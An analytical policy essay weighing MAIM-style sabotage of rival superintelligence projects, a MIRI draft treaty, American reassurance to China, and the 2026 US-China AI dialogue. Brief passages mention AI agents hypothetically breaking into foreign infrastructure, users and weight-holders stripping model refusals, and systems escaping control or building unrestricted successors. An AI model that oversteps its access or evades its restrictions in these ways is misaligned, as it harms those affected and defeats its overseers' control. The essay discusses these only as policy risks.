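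Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism applies the standards of retaliation to MAIM. They argue that a state can sabotage a project without having weapons that would survive a first strike, and that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who did it. They are right about those two conditions, but a state still has to notice a project, judge it correctly and succeed in stopping it, so the rest of the list applies to prevention too.

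The threat is also fairly mild. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objects that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. If success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 10, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of succeeding.

The real chance could be much lower. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of detecting a dangerous project in time is 60%, the chance of then identifying it correctly is 70%, and the chance that sabotage then works is 50%. The combined chance is 21%. The state that races therefore has a 79% chance of finishing, and the attempt has a net value of 69. For the combined chance to reach 90%, each of the three chances would have to be about 97%. Repeated sabotage attempts could raise the combined chance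 to at most 42% if the chances of detection and identification stayed the same.

More rivals would raise the odds that a dangerous project is stopped, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage if even one rival considers it too dangerous. If three rivals act independently and each has a 21% chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%. But more rivals also make a mistaken attack more likely, because the most frightened government can act alone, which is the unilateralist's curse again. If each of the three had a 5% chance in a given year of attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack would be 14%.

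Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined racer. The racer would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence, but a weaker claim than the original one, that states would have to assume their rivals would stop them.

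### Seeing the project in time

The first number in that calculation, 0.6, may be too high. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that governments would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, which don't reveal improvements in algorithms or training data. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power than they expected.

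Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, adds three more difficulties. Progress might come in a sudden jump that ends before a foreign government understands it. The work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States by his count. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so it could raise tensions. A government that expected sabotage would also have good reason to lie about its progress.

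These problems can cause both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China buying large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new method. Arnold fears that each side would strike the other's data centres early because it expected the other to strike first, a dynamic Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

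Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence for it. They argue that governments would misjudge each other with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the errors. The first point is only partly convincing, because a mistaken report about a rival's project could lead to an attack under MAIM, whereas without a policy of sabotage it might lead to an argument or more spending on research.

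It is also unclear how the inspections would start. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a government leverage to demand them. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the institute that gives his own views, not its position, he calls the leverage argument circular. He argues that a government can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and that it needs the inspections to see it. The government could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but he considers this close to blackmail and expects states to resist it. The two sides could avoid the problem if both wanted inspections for their own reasons, but then the inspections would depend less on the threat.

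### Agreeing where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja consider disruption justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country is building the next generation by itself. They think such a recursion is a clear enough line. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could act. A company may already be using AI to write most of its software, and the step from there to fully automated research could be short.

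Automation also increases gradually, which makes it hard to say when a developer has crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing. If an attack would do 10 units of harm to the attacker and each advance by its rival adds only 3 units of danger, no single advance justifies an attack, even though ten advances add 30 units of danger.

An earlier line also has problems. Developers can't forecast exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often make it much more capable after the main training is over. Abecassis points out that making a model better at programming also tends to make it better at AI research. A line that covered every such model would forbid a lot of ordinary commercial development, whose benefits Hendrycks and colleagues hope to keep.

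Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threat. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Governments could start with a vague line and make it clearer by talking to each other.

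A vague limit works better when both sides can see how close they are to it. People would notice a cyberattack that blacked out half a country, even if nobody had defined the limit beforehand, but they might not notice AI taking over the last tenth of a laboratory's research. When a law is vague, courts can also decide afterwards what was reasonable, and no court has comparable authority over two nuclear powers.

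Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are physical things that a foreign government has some chance of counting. This would mean giving up, or at least postponing, many of the benefits of more advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage would work

Large data centres are hard to protect from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is poor and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

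Abecassis accepts much of this but thinks sabotage would only slow a project down. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the two sides usually sabotage each other and continue more slowly. War games are weak evidence because their results depend so much on the players and the rules, but he has not seen even physical strikes stop AI development in one.

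A delay can still matter. If the United States led by seven months and China set the American project back by four, the lead would shrink by more than half. If the United States then did the same to China, the lead would return to seven months, with both countries four months behind schedule. That could leave more time for safety research, if someone used it for that. But the threat of such a delay would do little to deter a state that expected superintelligence to make it permanently secure.

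Because delay is a weak threat, Abecassis expects governments that rely on MAIM to move towards punishment, including attacks unrelated to AI. In the earlier example, a 21% chance of sabotage didn't come close to deterring a state that stood to gain 100. If every attempt also brought a punishment of 70 or more, whether or not the sabotage worked, racing would no longer be worthwhile. The punishment would have to be enormous if the prize was world domination, and the target would have strong reason to retaliate.

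### Keeping the conflict small

The target can also threaten to retaliate. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, the United States could ignore China's threats of sabotage.

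They describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. This would keep open the chance of an American victory, and they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a hidden, heavily protected race to cause panic. Both views could be right, which would leave governments with two dangerous choices.

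The ladder is meant to limit escalation by letting each side send warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja describe small acts of sabotage as a way to show a rival growing concern and a willingness to go further. But the rival may mistake secret sabotage for an ordinary failure and miss the warning. It may also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and respond to an attack that never happened. Open attacks avoid this confusion but are the most likely to bring retaliation.

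Writers also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the pursuit of total dominance and consider sabotage a form of self-defence. Their view has little support in current self-defence law, but they expect norms to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do.

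In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Because Iran was already at war, the attacks are weak evidence about whether a country at peace would bomb a data centre to stop a model from being trained.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined three ways fear of AGI might lead to war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and concluded that war is unlikely even with the three combined. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

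They based this on four factors, which the newsletter Import AI quotes: the shift in power a government expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Most of these count against attacking a nuclear power, for the reasons given in the previous section. An attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect it to arrive quickly and give the first country a lasting lead.

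This creates a difficulty for MAIM. Governments that don't believe AI could be decisive have little reason to sabotage anyone, so their threats aren't credible, but those that do believe it are the most likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja want security officials to take the danger seriously. If officials do, both deterrence and preventive attack may become more likely. Import AI describes a similar dilemma for anyone who explains powerful AI to politicians, though keeping politicians ignorant would leave them unprepared.

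Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. MAIM mostly concerns the second case, in which a country that is behind attacks the leader. The first could be more likely because a country that already had AGI might expect to attack more effectively and suffer less from retaliation. Their judgement rests on a framework and scenarios because AGI has never existed. A low chance of war also doesn't rule out secret interference.

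American policy discussion in 2026 has already turned to attacks by the leader. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out what might justify American action against a Chinese AGI project, and what form it could take. The South China Morning Post, in an article excerpted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*, reported that Stokes wanted the United States to prepare for scenarios including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. Planning for an attack doesn't mean favouring one, and an exercise might show officials how badly it could go. CNAS also weakens the case for a strike by warning that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment and wouldn't automatically bring dominance.

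Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, analyses the race to AGI as a series of games. Root eventually adds dangers that build up over time, such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that they could create conditions for countries to cooperate on limiting that spread. This fits the argument that states have more to discuss when they recognise a common danger than when they only fear each other. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI, whoever is ahead. They would not try to win the race or restrict its pace.

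### Force under an agreed rule

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that deals with some of Abecassis's objections to MAIM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

The proposed limits depend on how much computation is used to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for R1. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither. Anyone who gathered more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, because inspectors can't check chips they can't find. Existing AI systems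 could continue to operate.

The treaty would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without anyone's approval. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that it would require interviews with scientists, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence work.

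Enforcement would begin with controls on chip exports, diplomacy and economic sanctions. If a country still kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Force would therefore be a last resort against a country that broke a known rule, whereas under MAIM each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

Better information could improve the odds of stopping a project even if sabotage worked no better than before. If inspections raised the chances of detection and correct identification to 0.95 each, and sabotage had a 0.5 chance of success, the overall chance of stopping the project would be about 45%, more than twice the earlier figure. Sanctions might also work before anyone tried sabotage. And a country accused of cheating could invite inspectors in, which is a much safer way to correct a mistaken accusation than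 waiting for an attack.

The treaty would work best against a smaller country, because the United States and China could act against it together. If one of those two broke the agreement, the other would have to enforce it against a nuclear power. The violation would be clearer than under MAIM, but enforcement would carry the same dangers, including the risk of equally severe retaliation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty, and they suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency.

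Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect a voluntary halt to last, since armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They think treaties need a threat of force behind them, and Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a route to enforceable agreements. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in whether governments should start threatening sabotage before they have agreed on rules and inspections.

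### Safety or the balance of power

The threat of sabotage could improve safety by giving states a reason not to start the kind of automated research most likely to escape control. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a country's allies would have reason to fear such a project. But a government that mainly wants to preserve the balance of power would often choose different targets from one that mainly wants to prevent an accident.

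A country that was far ahead and very careful would alarm its rivals while posing a fairly small risk of an accident. A careless country that was slightly behind would pose a larger risk but might not seem worth attacking. Two careless countries that were equally advanced would maintain a balance of power but could still cause a catastrophe. If safety is the purpose, the rule has to apply to allies and to a government's own companies, even when they are behind.

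Stealing a rival's model shows the difference most clearly. Theft counts as a form of sabotage on the ladder, and it restores the balance by giving both sides the same system. But two governments, instead of one, can then lose control of it.

The same conflict affects security. MAIM depends on rivals being able to spy on and interfere with each other's laboratories, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep their models from terrorists and criminals. A laboratory can't easily keep everyone else out while leaving itself open to Chinese intelligence. Agreed inspections would be better, because a government can choose what inspectors see.

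Sabotage could also make a project more dangerous if it damaged the safeguards but left the model's abilities intact, or if the developer hurried to make up for lost time. It would also not persuade a rival that a lead is harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an article critical of MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. A government that fears domination more than an accident may need that assurance before it agrees to slow down.

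## Reassuring rivals that a lead will not be used against them

An assurance may calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressive one. The political scientist Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) compares two models of how states come into conflict. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and looks for signs of weakness, so a concession leads it to demand more. The standard example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, only for him to occupy Prague less than six months later. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack and arms itself in response. Some historians explain the start of the First World War this way.

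Choosing the wrong model can cause the war a government hopes to avoid. Jervis thought that supporters of the two models mostly disagreed about the rival's intentions, and that neither model fits every case.

### Which model fits the United States and China

The best evidence of whether a rival is aggressive or frightened is how it responds to concessions and pressure. An aggressive rival is likely to exploit a concession and back down under pressure, while a frightened one is likely to relax after a concession and arm or retaliate under pressure. An arms build-up alone is weak evidence, because both kinds of rival build weapons.

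The United States made a concession when it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, said China has ordered few of them and is trying to build its own. That looks more like fear of depending on America than a rush to exploit American weakness, although a country that hoped to dominate AI would also want its own chips.

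On 16 November 2026, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension end. This fits the deterrence model, in which firmness works. But The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives another explanation, that Xi Jinping wants calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry also said that China might still act later.

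Amodei paired his call for pacing with chip controls, and Chinese reactions to it fit the spiral model better. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

On AI, the evidence slightly favours the spiral model, but it is too thin to support a confident policy. China may both fear American AI and want to take control of Taiwan, in which case each model would fit part of the rivalry. Jervis suggested looking for policies that would do little harm if a government had misjudged its rival, such as buying weapons better suited to defence than attack. A promise not to use AI to destroy another state comes close to such a policy, because it gives an aggressive rival nothing it could use to expand.

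### The fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use a lead in AI against its rivals. They use "trampling" to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. A country that expects to be trampled might start a preventive war. Reassurance means giving that country good reason to believe it won't be. In the strategy they call restraint, the United States would decide not to trample its adversaries even if AI made it easy. It could still develop AI and compete with China in other ways.

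One obstacle is a form of the commitment problem, in which a coming shift in power makes promises hard to trust. The United States now has many reasons to keep its word, including trade, alliances and the fear of nuclear retaliation, but a decisive advantage might let it disregard them all. A president who means the promise may also be replaced by one who doesn't, or may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

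The appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* includes a simple example of the second problem. A rival that fights now loses c. A rival that waits loses V if a restrained American government turns aggressive and tramples it, which happens with probability p. The expected loss from waiting is pV, so the rival should wait only if p is at most c/V.

Suppose the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 if it were trampled, so the highest chance of being trampled it would accept is 20%. The United States gains a lasting advantage under a president who would never trample anyone, but each later president has a 10% chance of being willing to. The chance that at least one of the next two would be willing is 19%, and for the next three it is 27%. A rival that looked three presidents ahead would attack now, even though it completely trusted the current one.

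Reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure that the United States would gain the advantage. If it saw only a 50% chance of that, it would hold back until p passed 40%. A rival that expected to catch up would also need reassurance only until it did. The limit on p matters only if aggressive leaders would break the promise. If the penalty for breaking it exceeded anything they could gain, it wouldn't matter who was in charge.

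### Four kinds of costly signal

Anyone can make a promise, so political scientists look for costly signals. Most of their work concerns threats, such as mobilising troops, which shows that a government cares enough about a dispute to spend money on it. Patell and Guest apply the political scientist Kai Quek's four kinds of cost to promises of restraint.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example |
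|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that would damage the reputation of a president who broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI systems obey limits |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the payment back if it keeps the promise | A deposit with a third party |

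Sunk and instalment costs are poor ways to reassure a rival. Suppose war would also cost the United States 20, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 from using its lead against its rival. A restrained government would accept costs of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because peace would also give it time to make that gain. An aggressive government would accept any cost that a restrained one would, so the rival can't tell from the cost which kind of government it faces.

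Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they make using a lead against rivals less profitable. An aggressive government would still make the same promise, but if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 100, even that government would keep it.

It is hard to make the penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won. Other countries usually punish a state by treating it worse later, which they might no longer be able to do. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that fear of public disapproval can make assurances credible. But survey answers are weak evidence about a country that could dominate the world.

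### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible or extremely difficult. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for trampling, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when an operator orders them to.

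Nobody knows how to reliably keep dangerous abilities out of an AI system, or how to make it reliably refuse to use them against rivals. Such abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has its weights can cheaply remove the refusals. AI could also help invent a weapon that the armed forces then used without its help. And a system that would never help overpower a rival might still help build a successor without that restriction.

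Developers could try to make each system pass its refusals on to the next, but they also need to be able to correct a system's goals, and a commitment that no one could remove would take away part of that ability. Someone could also use the same method to make a malicious principle permanent.

### What could begin now

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be.

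| Measure | When it could begin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Now | Officials can give assurances without meaning them |
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | Now, as a signal | Models don't always follow their specifications |
| Restrained officials and stricter rules for using AI | Now | A later government can replace both |
| More power for Congress over the use of force | After new legislation | Fast or secret attacks may escape its control |
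| Limits built into AI chips | Perhaps after several years of development | Permitted research could still produce weapons |
| Weapons that can fire only in defence | After technical breakthroughs | Either side could try to deceive the sensors |
| Automatic penalties for striking first | After technical breakthroughs | A false alarm could disable vital systems |

The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, so developers could add the same principle to their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The obstacle is as much political as technical. The Pentagon wants "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts and cut ties with Anthropic for insisting on limits, so it is unlikely to welcome a model that might refuse an order because it would violate China's sovereignty.

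Congress could make a surprise attack harder to launch. Presidents must report the use of force within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them, but administrations have argued that some air strikes fall outside these rules. New legislation would need to be worded to cover AI attacks, which might involve no soldiers and finish in a day. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress could also tighten the exceptions that let presidents delay reporting covert operations to it or report them to only a few of its leaders.

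Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly promised not to strike first with weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that the Pentagon was close to having them.

The more speculative measures would restrict the United States much more. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The arrangement should have no fixed return date, because an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. A government strong enough to overpower its rivals might still take the chips back by force, though it would then have to attack two places at once.

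Active shields are weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to track its own location. Either type would reassure China only if the United States had few ordinary weapons left.

Automatic degradation would shut down something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres, if the United States struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A rival could try to trigger the shutdown by faking an American attack. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures like these today, and they aren't sure it should.

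### Restraint as a wider strategy

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in a different sense in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, to mean an old school of American foreign policy that favours trade and diplomacy over military commitments abroad. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear weapons still protect the United States, and that a gap between the two countries would matter only if it became large enough to endanger American security. They say Washington should therefore concentrate on data, computing power and supply chains at home, and depend less on trade restrictions, which China can retaliate against because it controls 98% of the world's gallium supply.

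This strategy could reassure China by removing some of the pressure on it. But Lonergan and Jensen also want the United States to try to lead the world in AI, with looser regulation at home. Chinese officials could easily mistake that for a race, and the strategy doesn't specify what the United States would do if it won. It also assumes that AI won't undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes support that assumption, but China may be less confident of it.

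The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller of RAND recommend could also make war less attractive. In the earlier example, a country that cut its loss from a rival's dominance from 100 to 50 would attack only if the chance of trampling passed 40%, instead of 20%. Better American defences would make the United States less likely to attack China if China took the lead, but only China's own defences would make China less likely to attack a leading United States. Reassurance and resilience would work better together, though a country's rivals might suspect that very strong defences were preparation for a first strike.

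### Three objections

One objection is that reassurance rewards an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that its purpose is to protect the United States from a very destructive war, and that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. This is a good answer for a promise not to trample China, because the United States would give up only the ability to destroy China. It is weaker for measures that leave American chips abroad or restrict weapons. China might also learn that it can win concessions by frightening Washington and ask for more, as the deterrence model predicts. Patell and Guest leave open how to limit the promises to reasonable demands such as respect for sovereignty.

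Verification is a more serious problem. China would need to know that the American systems it can see wouldn't help the United States dominate it, and that there are no hidden ones. Ruling out hidden systems is especially difficult, because it might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Partial evidence could still help. In the earlier example, China would no longer have a reason to attack if the evidence cut its estimate of the danger from 25% to 15%. But nobody knows how low that estimate would actually have to be, and the United States might not learn that it had failed to reassure China until China attacked.

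Reassurance also does little about loss of control. An American president can't keep a promise about a system that no longer obeys, and a rival that fears an accident has little reason to be comforted by good intentions. Patell and Guest suggest that reassurance could help indirectly, because a less frightened rival may develop AI less recklessly. Research on making models follow their specifications would help with both reassurance and loss of control. But a leader that reassured everyone and then raced ahead could still cause a catastrophe.

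### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of wider trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

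The channel between the two governments could help in a crisis like the one that might have followed if OpenAI's agents had broken into Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't an attack. A message would not be enough, because an attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident. The government sending the message would need to provide evidence, such as the agents' logs, or help stop the agents.

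The two governments haven't said publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could be more useful than general assurances, since safety tests help both countries and don't require either to trust the other's intentions.

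US and Chinese military officials also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If China treats the AI channel the same way, the channel could close during a crisis, when both sides would need it most.

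Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentions human control of AI but no military limits. It adds that Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

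The Shenzhen understanding is a weak signal because nobody has defined human involvement or explained how to check it. An officer who spent a minute and a half approving each AI-generated target might satisfy the understanding. It could still be a start if the two armed forces worked out which decisions a person must make and how long that person should have.

The governments planned the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. Even the dialogue may be fragile, because it grew out of the trade talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce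 runs only until 10 January 2027.
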